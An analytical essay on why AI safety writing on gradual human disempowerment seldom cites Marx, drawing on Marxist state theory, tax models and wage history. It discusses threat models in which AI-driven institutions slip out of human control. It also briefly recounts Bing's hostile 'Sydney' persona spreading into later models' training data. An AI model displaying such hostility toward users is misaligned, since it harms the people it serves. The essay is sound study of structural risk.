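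The pressure to avoid offence is greater when officials have little interest in AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, contrasts Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit with its 2025 successor in Paris, where Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. An author with one chance to persuade such an official has good reason to remove anything that might distract from the argument.

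### Whether authors acted on it

In the first footnote of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues decline to argue about whether present institutions are "ethical or just". A writer who wanted to keep both free-market defenders and socialists reading would do the same.

The footnote also clarifies the claim that economies and governments are now "fairly aligned" with what people want, which many readers could mistake for praise. Readers on the left are the most likely to object, so the footnote may have been written to reassure them at least as much as conservatives. The argument also doesn't depend on whether institutions are fair. If they serve people partly because they need people's work, losing that need is dangerous either way.

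Other passages make it hard to believe that the paper was edited to avoid offending Republicans. It says that markets have no built-in ethical limits and that demand sustains a human trafficking industry. It treats unions' possible loss of leverage as a harm, and it proposes taxing AI revenue. Anyone editing for conservative readers would surely have softened these lines before worrying about a citation to Marx's *Capital*. Most of the paper's authors also had affiliations outside the United States, including Charles University in Prague, a British government research agency and universities in Montreal and Toronto. The authors may still have had Washington in mind, since the leading AI companies are American.

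The paper never mentions Marx, so it gives no reason for leaving him out. Alexander, Dafoe and the LessWrong user who avoided blaming "capital" have all explained how they came to their ideas or wording, but none gave readers' reactions as a reason. This is only mild evidence against the explanation, because people may not admit to tailoring their writing to an audience, especially to that audience. An early draft that cited Marx, or an email from a co-author advising against it, would settle the question for that paper.

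### Blog posts and Chinese journals

If authors leave Marx out for the sake of officials and funders, he should appear more often in writing not meant for them, and at first sight he does. Alexander discussed him in several blog posts, and LessWrong users have argued about him under pseudonyms, whereas the two papers whose reference lists were fully searched do not cite him. After Andreessen's October 2023 manifesto named communists among the enemies of technology, a reader commenting on a post by Marcus (2023), a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, pointed out that Marx had been one of the first techno-optimists.

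The people who mention Marx informally are mostly not the people who write the papers. Bloggers also review whatever they have been reading, and commenters respond to whatever others bring up, so Marx would appear more often in their writing even if no one were hiding him. Better evidence of hiding would be an author who names Marx informally but leaves him out of papers. What little evidence there is on this goes against the idea that authors omit him to suit their audience. In a forum post about the production web, Critch credited Alexander and the sociologist Charles Perrow rather than Marx. Dafoe named three older theorists of technology in a long podcast interview, but not Marx, although a Google DeepMind employee may still be careful when speaking in public.

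In China, by contrast, academics have an incentive to cite Marx. Students take compulsory courses in Marxism, universities have schools devoted to it, and the state's main fund for social science has a separate category for it. Chinese philosophers therefore write about AI in Marx's terms. In 2020 Sun Weiping, a philosopher at Shanghai University, published an article in a leading Chinese journal on AI and a "new alienation", in which people come to serve the intelligent systems they have built. Marx used "alienation" to describe how the things people make become a foreign power over them. Sun's worry is close to the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

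The example shows that an author can easily draw on Marx when writing about AI if doing so doesn't hurt their career. American or European authors might not cite him even if they felt equally free, because they may not have spent years studying him as a Chinese philosopher has. Even in China, the incentive to cite Marx has limits. In 2018 police detained Marxist students who had supported workers in Shenzhen trying to form a union, so it is safer there to quote Marx on alienation than to apply his ideas to a local employer.

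Chinese computer scientists who work on loss of control would make a better comparison, because they have taken compulsory courses in Marxism and publish in both Chinese and English. If they cite Marx only in Chinese, their international readers are the likely reason. If they cite him in neither language, the habits of computer science are a better explanation.

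## Writers who do connect capital with AI

Chinese philosophers have a career reason to connect Marx with AI. Writers elsewhere, including two science fiction authors, a political scientist, a journalist and a lawyer, have compared capitalism with AI without that incentive. Few of them work on AI safety, and most don't draw on Marx.

### Corporations as the machines that technologists fear

In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI whose only task is to pick strawberries, and that destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. This is a version of Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", which turns everything into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. Chiang (2017) argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that technologists find such a story believable because they already run companies that behave this way. A startup also tries to grow exponentially and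 destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly.

Chiang, a science fiction writer, thinks the strawberry picker lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's actions are a good idea. The people in charge of corporations presumably have that ability, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Instead, they are expected to replace their own judgment of what is good with "whatever the market decides". He finds it ironic that people hope to align a superintelligence with human goals when nobody aligned Facebook or Amazon with them.

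This is close to Marx's capitalist as "capital personified". But Chiang's closest reference to Marx is a saying about the end of capitalism that he associates with the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson. He wants companies to recognise the consequences of what they do and behave better, not to abandon capitalism. The Staffordshire potters had recognised the consequences too, but could not act on them alone. Chiang mentions regulation, but he ends by hoping for better behaviour, though his own account of what the market rewards gives little reason to expect it.

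In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress that same December, the novelist Charles Stross also compared corporations, which he called "slow AI", with paperclip maximisers. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, says one can't unsee the comparison. People have drawn opposite lessons from it. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summed up the talk as advice not to worry about AI, because corporations are already the runaway machine. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog thought Stross was using the history of corporations to predict how AI would develop. On that reading, the comparison is a warning about AI, because governments have found corporations hard to control even though people do all the work inside them.

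Alexander (2018) replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* and accepted the likeness between capitalism and AI. He argued that evolution, capitalism and electoral politics each optimise for one thing and neglect the rest of what people value. Facebook's staff, for example, know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. He rejected Chiang's conclusion that fears of AI reveal more about technologists than about AI. He pointed out that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, yet nobody takes this as proof that fusion plants will never exist. He added that the fears came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley's billionaires adopted them later.

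Alexander is right that if competition makes companies ruthless, and those companies are building AI, there is more to fear from AI, not less. One of his readers defended Chiang by saying the essay was really about capitalism and only used AI to illustrate it. That is mostly fair, but Chiang does treat superintelligence as a distraction from the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. Chiang later told Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

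This exchange suggests a reason for the missing citations that has little to do with communism. AI safety researchers have often heard the comparison with capitalism used to argue that their subject isn't real. Someone who hears "the real danger is capitalism" as a dismissal has no obvious reason to read a theory of capitalism. Economists had other complaints about Chiang. One wrote in *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) that economists love his fiction but that the essay was "an incoherent mess".

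*Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) recommends treating the two kinds of problem separately. If AI makes a doctor much faster, the managers of a practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. Whether they do depends on market incentives, not the technology. The distinction works less well for loss of control, because market incentives also affect how long a company tests a model before releasing it.

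### Markets and bureaucracies

Some members of the rationalist community like to draw language models as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, hiding behind a smiling mask. In the stories, shoggoths are slaves who revolt against their makers. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, the political scientist Farrell (2023) replied that people have lived among shoggoths for two centuries. The piece expands an essay he wrote for The Economist with the statistician Cosma Shalizi.

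Their older shoggoths are markets and bureaucracies, and Farrell adds democracy. Each handles more information than any one person could by discarding most of the detail. Farrell relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek for his account of markets. A company that makes car batteries needs to know the price of lithium, but not how anyone mines it. He relies for bureaucracies on James Scott, an anarchist social scientist, who described how officials replace local knowledge with a few simple categories so that they can tax and govern. Opinion polls similarly simplify the public's views, and language models simplify the written record. Shalizi (2023), in *On Shoggothim*, therefore calls these models recent and still minor members of an old family of monsters.

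Shalizi first made the argument in a 2010 blog post, writing that markets and bureaucracies have "an implacable drive" to expand and draw in more of the world. Hayek explains how prices coordinate people who know little about each other, but not why markets keep spreading to things that had no price before. Marx tried to explain that spread with his formula M–C–M′, so one would expect a reference to him here. Farrell also discusses alienation, which Marx wrote about at length, but takes his example from Franz Kafka.

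*Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a later article by another writer in Compact, uses Marxist vocabulary to discuss Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 paper, *AI as Social Technology*. Marxists use "reification" to mean mistaking a relation between people for a thing. The article's title plays on a famous essay by the Hungarian Marxist György Lukács.

Farrell thinks that anyone who understands all this will stop worrying about a revolt of the machines. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues call the idea of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". This is reasonable for a model that only answers questions, but it fits less well now that companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

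The disempowerment thesis doesn't require a revolt. Farrell asks whether language models might carry information better than prices do, and whether officials who use them will make decisions nobody can trace. Kulveit and colleagues ask similar questions about the economy and the state. If markets and bureaucracies already escape the control of the people inside them, replacing those people with AI is unlikely to restore it. Farrell's account therefore supports the thesis better than it supports his own lack of concern.

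### Writers who use *Capital*

The most thorough Marxist treatment of advanced AI is *Inhuman Power* (2019), by the Canadian scholars Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff. They expect AI to become part of what Marx called the general conditions of production, as railways and the telegraph did in his time. They also ask what would happen if companies built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

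Most Marxists would say that AGI is still a machine and therefore creates no new value. *Inhuman Power* questions this on Marx's own terms. Marx defined labour-power as the mental and physical capabilities that a person uses in producing something useful. He said that an architect, unlike a bee, first builds the house in imagination. A general intelligence could do that too, so its work might count as labour, and capital could in principle go on without people. Nick Land had welcomed a similar prospect, but *Inhuman Power* is hostile to it.

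Marx's workers sell their labour-power because they own nothing else to sell. But a company would own its machines outright, as a planter owned slaves, and Marx counted the price of a slave as fixed capital, like the price of a machine. The book's argument is therefore strongest for machines that have to sell their labour to pay for their own upkeep. Robin Hanson, an economist with no interest in Marx, had already described such machines in his work on uploads, and they are the case that a Marxist theory of AGI needs.

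Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, also uses Marx openly in his 2026 essay *Extinction-level capitalism*. He borrows Marx's observation in *Capital* that workers who smashed textile machines took time to learn to attack the way capital used machinery and not the machinery itself. Butterick concludes that there are two ways to study the risks of AI. One treats AI as a new technology that creates new dangers, such as easier hacking. The other treats it as an instrument of capital that speeds up centuries-old trends, which makes history good evidence about where it will lead.

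One of his examples, which he takes from Langdon Winner, is a tomato harvester that only large growers could afford. The machine worked as designed, and as a result the other growers could not compete. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

Butterick expects AI companies to placate the people they put out of work by giving them goods and services directly, as employers once did in company towns. People would then side with the companies against the government. They would also have fewer rights, because the American constitution stops the state from cutting off a critic's unemployment benefit but doesn't stop a company from withdrawing its gifts. Kulveit and colleagues worry about dependence on the state rather than on firms. Butterick's forecast is speculative, since a government facing mass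 unemployment would have strong reasons to tax the companies instead.

Butterick observes that Americans mostly use "Marxist" as an insult, but he quotes Marx anyway. He published his essay on his own website and doesn't depend on AI safety donors. The audience management explanation predicts that an author with little to lose would be willing to quote Marx, though Butterick is only one case. He also regards human extinction as a remote possibility, like a lightning strike, and thinks talk of it hides the more likely political damage.

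### Extinction risk in Jacobin

In early 2024 the American socialist magazine Jacobin made the risk of extinction from AI its cover story. The journalist Garrison Lovely spoke with about three dozen people for the article, from Yudkowsky to critics who care more about AI's present harms. He summed up the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity" and wrote that AGI would be capitalists' ideal worker, since it would need no wages or breaks and could not join a union.

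Lovely also criticised his own side. Left-wing friends had told him that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence, but this did not reassure him. Alexander had raised the same objection to Chiang. Lovely thought that socialists who ignored what future AI might do were giving up their say in how people would use it.

Lovely then presented the article to effective altruists, who mostly liked it. One said it was the best reporting on AI they had seen. Others disputed the part about capitalism, saying that the Soviet Union had handled dangerous weapons no more safely. Lovely answered that firms pursue profit and leave the risk to everyone else, whereas governments also have to think about stability and popular support. Another reader argued that AI needs vast amounts of computing equipment and that private owners have a much stronger personal reason to buy it than officials do, which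 this reader mostly counted in capitalism's favour.

Readers discussed the substance of Lovely's argument, although one suspected him of wanting left-wing credentials. They received him far better than LessWrong received the newcomer who posted there a year later blaming capitalism. Lovely had interviewed leading researchers and didn't claim to have proved that humanity was doomed, and his readers were effective altruists, who include fewer libertarians than LessWrong's readers do. People in these circles will evidently discuss an argument about capitalism when its author has researched it carefully.

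### Alignment as an economic problem

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) approach AI from post-growth economics, which criticises the pursuit of GDP growth in rich countries. They argue that people cannot expect AI to serve human values if they develop it within an economy that doesn't. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects AI to make a few people richer and most people poorer, and blames the capitalist system rather than AI.

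Some writers who connect capital with AI make an argument in two parts. The first is the usual structural argument that competition and the pursuit of profit push companies to neglect safety. The second is that an economy organized around endless growth would train AI to pursue growth as a goal. The second part is much weaker, because developers don't train models to raise GDP, and a model built in a growth-oriented economy need not adopt growth as a goal.

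O'Neill and colleagues propose "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough instead of maximising any one thing. They think an AI with this aim would be less likely to behave like a paperclip maximiser. But Bostrom had already argued that even an AI that only has to make a million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, and could go on using resources to check. The paper also suggests limits on the energy and computing power that AI may use, and these don't depend on the AI's goals in this way.

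The paper also recommends non-profit AI companies, worker ownership, and an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre. As Marx would have pointed out, a company with new owners would still face pressure from its competitors. The international laboratory deals with this problem better, provided nobody can build a rival to it. O'Neill and colleagues even suggest that AGI could make a new kind of democratic socialism possible, because it might do the calculations that earlier planners could not.

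The paper by O'Neill and colleagues doesn't mention Marx in its main text or list him among its 85 references. They cannot have been trying to hide an anti-capitalist argument, and they don't avoid old books, since they cite Thorstein Veblen, an American critic of capitalism who wrote in the 1890s. They also cite an article on data workers from *Capital & Class*, a journal of Marxist economics, and a book about seizing "the means of computation", a play on Marx's "means of production". The explanation that writers leave Marx out because their sources do fits this paper well, because it draws mainly on ecological economists such as Herman Daly.

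The reference list also shows that a missing reference can mean very little. O'Neill and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky and Soares's recent book on extinction, but not Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose argument is much closer to their own. No one would suggest that they left it out for political reasons.

### Marxists on AI

Marxists write a good deal about AI, but seldom about AI safety. One example is *Vectors for Workers* (2025) by Pasquinelli, who is among the best-known Marxist writers on AI. He gave it as the Deutscher Memorial Prize lecture at the journal *Historical Materialism*'s annual conference in London. Its bibliography runs to several pages but includes no work on AI safety, and the text mentions AGI once, in passing, as a promise of emancipation.

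Pasquinelli regards AI as codified labour. He starts from Charles Babbage, who noticed that dividing up a job makes it cheaper. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and only two of them need a skilled worker at £3 an hour. If the skilled worker does everything, the job costs £30. If someone on £1 an hour does the easy part, it costs £14. Dividing the work also shows which steps are simple enough for a machine. Before Babbage designed his calculating engine, the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had divided the calculation of tables among many people in the same way.

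Pasquinelli thinks AI continues this history. Low-paid online workers labelled the images in ImageNet, an early dataset for modern AI, and language models learn from what millions of people have written. He concludes that automation is never autonomous, because it always depends on "living labour" to renew it. He expects AI to replace workers at first and move them into new jobs later. If he is right, gradual disempowerment cannot happen, because the institutions that now need people will continue to need them.

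Pasquinelli's account of where AI came from is convincing, but it doesn't show that AI will always need people to learn from. Pasquinelli's main evidence is "model collapse", the finding by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024 that models get worse when developers train them repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Developers can avoid much of this by keeping human text in the training data, and where a computer can check the answers, a system can learn from its own attempts. Chiang mentioned an example in 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which became the world's best Go player by playing only against itself.

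Pasquinelli also said that language models were increasingly struggling because of model collapse, but the evidence at the time suggested they were improving. On one broad test of cognitive abilities, which O'Neill and colleagues cite, GPT-4 scored 27% in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. Models have kept improving quickly since the lecture.

A second reason for the neglect is distrust of the people who warn about superintelligence. Many of them run or fund AI companies, although a warning can be self-interested and still correct. Butterick complains that chief executives keep comparing their own products to machines from science fiction films. Chiang considered whether the warnings were a deliberate distraction but decided they were probably sincere, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would gain most from such a trick, was not worried about AI.

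The third reason is a habit of thinking about who owns machines rather than what the machines might do. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* criticizes socialists who design whole economies for treating technology as neutral hardware that a different class will put to better use. But if a system's present owners cannot control it, a workers' council could not control it either, so changing the owner would not solve the problem.

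In 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans criticised the left for ignoring AI's progress. Pasquinelli's remarks about struggling models support his criticism. It is less fair to *Inhuman Power*, which took AGI seriously three years before ChatGPT, or to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI. The left has paid much more attention to AI's current effects on jobs than to what AI may be able to do later.

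### What the neglect on both sides implies

Citing Marx can be politically damaging in Washington or on LessWrong, but that cannot explain why a Marxist speaking to other Marxists in London left out Bostrom and Kulveit. Something else must explain his omission, and it could also have led AI safety researchers to leave out Marx. Both groups mostly cite what people in their own field already cite. Even when they share a source, they use it differently. Kasirzadeh builds on Jay Forrester's *World Dynamics*, while Pasquinelli criticises the book for leaving out workers and their struggles.

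Political associations may also put Marxists off AI safety research, since some probably associate "superintelligence" with Silicon Valley billionaires. There is also a difference of theory, because a writer who believes that machines will always depend on human labour has little use for a literature about machines that no longer need it.

Lack of contact explains more of the Marxists' failure to cite AI safety research than of AI safety researchers' failure to cite Marx. Marx is one of the most widely read authors in the world, and AI safety researchers have all heard of him. Most papers on structural AI risk are only a few years old, so a Marxist philosopher could easily have missed them.

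## What the field loses and avoids by leaving Marx out

AI safety researchers and Marxists ignore each other, which matters only if one side has something the other could use. The disempowerment thesis addresses why governments look after some people and not others, and what machines do to wages. Marxists argued about both questions for decades, which makes these two parts of the thesis a fair test.

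### Why governments look after investors

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Their precedent is the rentier state, which lives on oil or a similar source of income. It taxes its people lightly, so they take less part in politics, and it can pay to keep the elite and the army loyal. (Norway found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, perhaps because it already was one.)

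This explains why a state might stop listening to its citizens, but not whom it would listen to instead. Kulveit and colleagues mention lobbying, with the tobacco industry as an example. Marxists debated the question more fully in the journal New Left Review between 1969 and 1976. Ralph Miliband, of the London School of Economics, had shown that senior civil servants, judges and ministers mostly came from the same social background as business owners. Poulantzas, a Greek theorist working in Paris, replied that their background did not matter. He thought the state would protect capitalism whoever ran it, because of its place in the system, and that it sometimes had to overrule individual capitalists to do so. Miliband objected that this left no room for anyone to make a decision.

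The American sociologist Fred Block supplied the missing mechanism in "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule", a 1977 essay reprinted in Block's *Revising state theory* (1987). Officials need a healthy economy because in a slump the government collects less tax and struggles to borrow, and voters turn against whoever is in office. Private owners decide how much to invest, so they have a veto over policy even if none of them thinks about politics. Each one only has to judge whether an investment still looks safe. Block treats lobbying as secondary to this power, comparing it to the icing on a cake.

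He describes what tends to happen when a left-wing government wins an election and tries to carry out major reforms:

1. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency.
2. Wages and benefits rise, and firms raise prices to protect their profits. The trade balance worsens and money leaves the country.
3. The government either gives up its programme or imposes controls on prices, imports and currency.
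4. The controls frighten domestic firms, which stop investing. Unemployment and shortages follow, and the government loses an election or the army removes it.

Block had Chile under Salvador Allende in mind, among other cases. Chile is weak evidence for a process that needs no conspiracy, because the American government was also working to damage Chile's economy. France is better evidence. Its Socialist government raised wages and benefits in 1981, the franc came under pressure, and by 1983 the government had turned to austerity.

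Critch would recognise this as a robust agent-agnostic process. It also corrects the picture of a state that no longer needs anyone, because if most tax revenue came from a few AI companies, officials would depend heavily on whoever decided how much those companies invest. Those decisions might be made by the companies' owners at first and by AI systems later.

Block also explains how reforms get through despite the veto. Workers press for them, and officials grant the versions that alarm investors least and add most to officials' own powers. The largest reforms come during wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a major war, the government controls the movement of capital, and military orders keep factories busy whatever investors think.

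Gradual disempowerment could happen without any such opening. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy might appear to thrive. Officials would then have a lot to lose by scaring investors, and workers would have less to bargain with. If Block is right, a government could protect people's influence more easily in a slump than in an AI boom. The disempowerment paper doesn't make this practical point about timing.

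The veto is not absolute. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, points out that earlier research had trouble explaining why business so often loses political battles. Newer work treats investors' power as variable. For example, banks that earn much of their profit abroad can more easily ignore threats from regulators at home. Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without the Structure*, defends the older theory as an account of which policies governments never seriously consider, and leaves the newer one to explain how they choose among the rest. This division is sensible, but it makes the older theory hard to test, because there is little evidence of why nobody proposed a particular policy.

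### A tax that leaves investment alone

If investors had a veto, a government could not take much from them to support everyone else. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) examined this theory with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. They concluded that it is false once the right taxes and transfers are in place, because almost any division of consumption between owners and wage earners is then compatible with continued private investment. But the theory may be true before such a policy begins, because investment falls while owners are expecting it.

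A simplified example with a single owner shows why. In this example, she decides what happens to her profits, she invests in order to spend more later, and the government can tell which profits she invests. She has £100 of profit and can earn 10% by reinvesting it. Without taxes, she can spend £100 now or £110 next year.

Now the government takes 50% of whatever she doesn't reinvest. If she takes the money out today, she keeps £50. If she reinvests all £100 and takes out £110 next year, she keeps £55, which is still 10% more. In effect, the government puts up half of the investment and collects half of the proceeds. A 90% tax would leave her £10 now or £11 next year, so waiting would still earn her 10%. Under an ordinary 50% tax on all profits, though, she would have only £50 to invest. It would earn £5, and the government would take half of that. She could spend £50 now or £52.50 next year,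 so her reward for waiting would drop to 5%.

The government can give the money it collects to wage earners. The owner consumes less, but she has no reason to invest a smaller share of her profits.

This works only if she expects the tax rate to stay the same. If *r* is the return on investment, *t*₀ is this year's tax on uninvested profits and *t*₁ is next year's, each pound of spending she gives up now lets her spend

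(1 + *r*)(1 – *t*₁) / (1 – *t*₀)

next year. When the two rates are equal, they cancel out.

| Tax this year | Tax next year | Spending next year for each £1 given up now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | £1.10 |
| 50% | 50% | £1.10 |
| 0% | 50% | £0.55 |
| 50% | 40% | £1.32 |

The third row is the problem for reformers, because a party that wins an election by promising a 50% tax gives owners a strong reason to take their money out before the tax starts. Investment falls and people lose their jobs while the government still has nothing to hand out. This fits Block's scenario, in which confidence drops as soon as the left wins. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because an owner who wants a steady standard of living might save more before the tax, expecting to have less afterwards.

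In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (1995), Wallerstein and Przeworski extended the argument to capital that can move abroad. They found that this mobility limits taxes further only when investors expect tax rates to rise. With stable rates and the right kind of tax, a government can collect substantial sums from uninvested profits without reducing private investment.

### What this adds to proposals for taxing AI

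Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing the revenue that AI generates, but a revenue tax ignores a company's costs and whether it reinvests its profit. A company that sells £100 million of AI services and spends £90 million to provide them would pay £5 million under a 5% tax, half its profit, even if it meant to reinvest every pound. A rival with the same revenue and costs of £97 million would go from a £3 million profit to a £2 million loss. A tax on uninvested profits avoids both problems.

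Governments may well debate an AI tax for years before they pass one, and owners could spend those years taking money out. A moderate tax that starts early and stays the same would do less damage than a large one that everybody expects. A surprise tax could also work, but probably only once, because investors would then expect another.

The model also reveals a problem with the tax, which is that a company that reinvests everything pays nothing. This does no harm if the owners will eventually want to spend their profits, as the simplified version assumes. But Marx's capitalist accumulates for the sake of accumulating, and in the production web companies keep trading with one another without any human customers. A tax that exempts investment would exempt this loop too, so it would raise less and less money as the loop took over the economy. To support people at that stage, a government would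 have to tax reinvestment and accept slower growth. Economists usually see slower growth as a drawback, but someone worried about gradual disempowerment might welcome it.

The model also doesn't show that a government would *want* to redistribute anything. Przeworski and Wallerstein ask what a government could do without losing investment, while Kulveit and colleagues ask why it would redistribute once it no longer needs its citizens. A good proposal for taxing AI has to answer both questions, and the Marxist debate helps mostly with the first.

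### Marx's forecast about wages

The second case is less flattering to Marx. He and Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) that the modern worker sinks deeper into poverty as industry advances. In *Capital* he wrote that as capital accumulates, the worker's lot, "be his payment high or low, must grow worse".

Scholars disagree about what Marx was predicting. On the absolute reading, workers would be able to buy less and less. On the relative reading, they might buy more but would fall further behind the owners. Marx illustrated this in 1849 with a small house that seems to shrink to a hut when somebody builds a palace next to it. On a third reading, work itself would become harsher and more degrading. The *Manifesto* fits the absolute reading best, but the sentence in *Capital* doesn't fit that reading because it allows for high pay. Marx also said that circumstances modify this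 law, as they do all others, which makes the law hard to refute.

The economic historian Robert Allen has compared wages with output in Britain, the country Marx knew best. The last column and the last row below follow from his figures:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage | Wage relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% | –23% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% | +17% |
| 1780–1900 | +177% | +150% | –10% |

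(The last column is only a rough guide to labour's share of income, because the wage and output series adjust for different prices.)

Allen calls the first period "Engels' pause", after Engels's 1845 book on the English working class. When Marx and Engels wrote the *Manifesto*, workers had gained very little from sixty years of industrial growth. The relative reading describes those years well, but it failed as a forecast, and the absolute reading failed badly. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at around 60% for more than a century. If the share stays constant, pay per worker doubles whenever output per worker does.

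Marx had a theory of why wages would not keep rising. As Block summarises it, workers win higher pay, employers respond by bringing in machines, and the displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs. Wages then stay low until a boom makes labour scarce again. Marx expected the pool of unemployed to grow over time. In practice, booms kept bringing the unemployed back into work, because the new machines still needed people to work alongside them.

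Implicit alignment offers an explanation for why Marx's forecast has failed for a century and a half. Firms could not grow without workers, so over time they had to share the gains. Unions and labour laws helped too, but strikes only put pressure on employers who can't easily replace the strikers. If AI could fill the new jobs as well as the old ones, a boom would no longer make labour scarce and raise wages, as it does in Marx's cycle, and his forecast could then come true.

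But the first row of the table does not fit this explanation well. Mill owners in 1800 needed workers just as much as their grandsons did, and wages barely rose. Britain's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, so an employer could usually find somebody else. Allen puts more weight on a shortage of capital, which kept profits high until investment caught up. On either account, firms' need for labour raises wages only when labour is also scarce.

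This suggests that implicit alignment is better defined by how hard people are to replace, since that is what protects them. AI could weaken that protection long before it makes people unnecessary. A company might still employ thousands of people but pay them little, because a copy of an AI system could do any of their jobs for slightly more.

The failed forecast should also make AI safety researchers more careful. Many people besides Marx have predicted that machines would ruin workers, and they have mostly been wrong about the economy as a whole. The range of work that AI may be able to do is a good reason to expect a different result this time, but Engels' pause shows how hard that result would be to recognise. A fall in wages relative to output could be the start of a permanent decline or of a pause that lasts sixty years. Researchers would learn more from watching what happens when demand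 recovers, and whether people who have lost their jobs to AI find others at similar pay.

### The case for leaving Marx out

The first reason to leave Marx out is that most economists reject his theory of value. An author who wants only Marx's account of competition has to tell readers to ignore the theory that fills much of the same book. That warning can take a paragraph, and readers may reasonably ask why the author didn't choose a source that doesn't need one. Even the sympathetic editors whose series included Roemer's *Analytical Marxism* hoped to free Marxist thought from "increasingly discredited methods and presuppositions".

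Governments that claimed to follow Marx caused famines and terror that killed tens of millions of people, and they put the economy under officials whom nobody could remove. A theory of how people lose control of their institutions should treat this record as a central example. Adam Przeworski, who worked on the tax model, recalls a small part of it in *What Have I Learned from Marx and What Still Stands?* (2021). After the Second World War, Marxists were losing a debate with positivists in a Polish philosophy journal, so in 1948 the authorities closed the journal and expelled the positivists from the University of Warsaw.

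One can condemn this record and still use the theory of competition, since a famine in Ukraine doesn't change the threat a cotton manufacturer faces from his rivals. Przeworski says he never believed in Marx's theory of history or the promise of communism, but was drawn to some of Marx's intuitions for most of his life. The record counts much more against Marx's remedy. An AI safety researcher who recommended state ownership of AI would have to explain how citizens could keep control of the state.

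The best argument for omission is that other people can make Marx's useful points without citing him, just as physicists can calculate an orbit without citing Newton. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, published in the London Review of Books, Jon Elster quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that a science which hesitates to forget its founders is lost. Elster sees much to be said for letting the valuable parts of Marxism merge with the rest of social science.

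Even the theory of the state fits this argument. The 2008 reprint of *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* opens by calling the power of investors over governments the "only distinctive claim of Marxist political theory". Yet in the abstract of their 1988 article, Przeworski and Wallerstein say that neoclassical theorists make the claim too. Charles Lindblom, who was not a Marxist, compared the market to a prison for policymakers. A paper on AI could cite Lindblom and the tax model instead of *Capital* and lose almost nothing.

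But a field can forget its founder without harm only if it keeps the work that came after him, as physicists who never read Newton still learn mechanics. The disempowerment paper discusses how AI profits might free governments from depending on their citizens, but it does not cite Lindblom, Block, or Przeworski and Wallerstein. Missing this later research is a greater loss than leaving out Marx's name, and researchers who avoid anything Marxist are less likely to find it.

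### Which claims are old

Someone who knows this literature might complain that AI safety researchers have repackaged old social theory. For several of the main claims, that is largely true:

| Claim | Earlier version | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Firms must adopt cheaper methods or fail | Marx, 1867 | Firms can copy the method faster |
| Machines can make workers worse off | David Ricardo, 1821, and Marx | Fewer jobs remain for people to move into |
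| Governments favour those who invest | Marxists and Lindblom, 1960s to 1980s | Investment may depend on fewer companies |
| States neglect people they don't need to tax | Research on rentier states, 1980s | The state may not need soldiers or officials either |
| Institutions can run without people | None in a developed form | Makes it possible |

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge part of this debt by citing Tilly and the work on rentier states. Their repackaging also has some value. Nobody had put these mechanisms together to ask what happens if all of them weaken at once, and the argument that each institution's drift speeds up the others goes beyond the sources.

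The thesis is most original in the last row. Marx imagined factories that hardly needed workers, but he still expected people to own them, invent the machines, run the government and fight its wars. The Marxist theories of the state also assume human officials. Even dictators have needed police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that an automated army would do neither.

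The same is true of culture. Marx thought that the ruling ideas of an age are those of its ruling class, but on his account people still have to think them and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of culture spreading partly through AI. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar personality in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. People did most of the spreading, so Sydney only hints at a culture that could continue without them. It was harmless enough, but nothing in *Capital* would have led anyone to look for this kind of spread.
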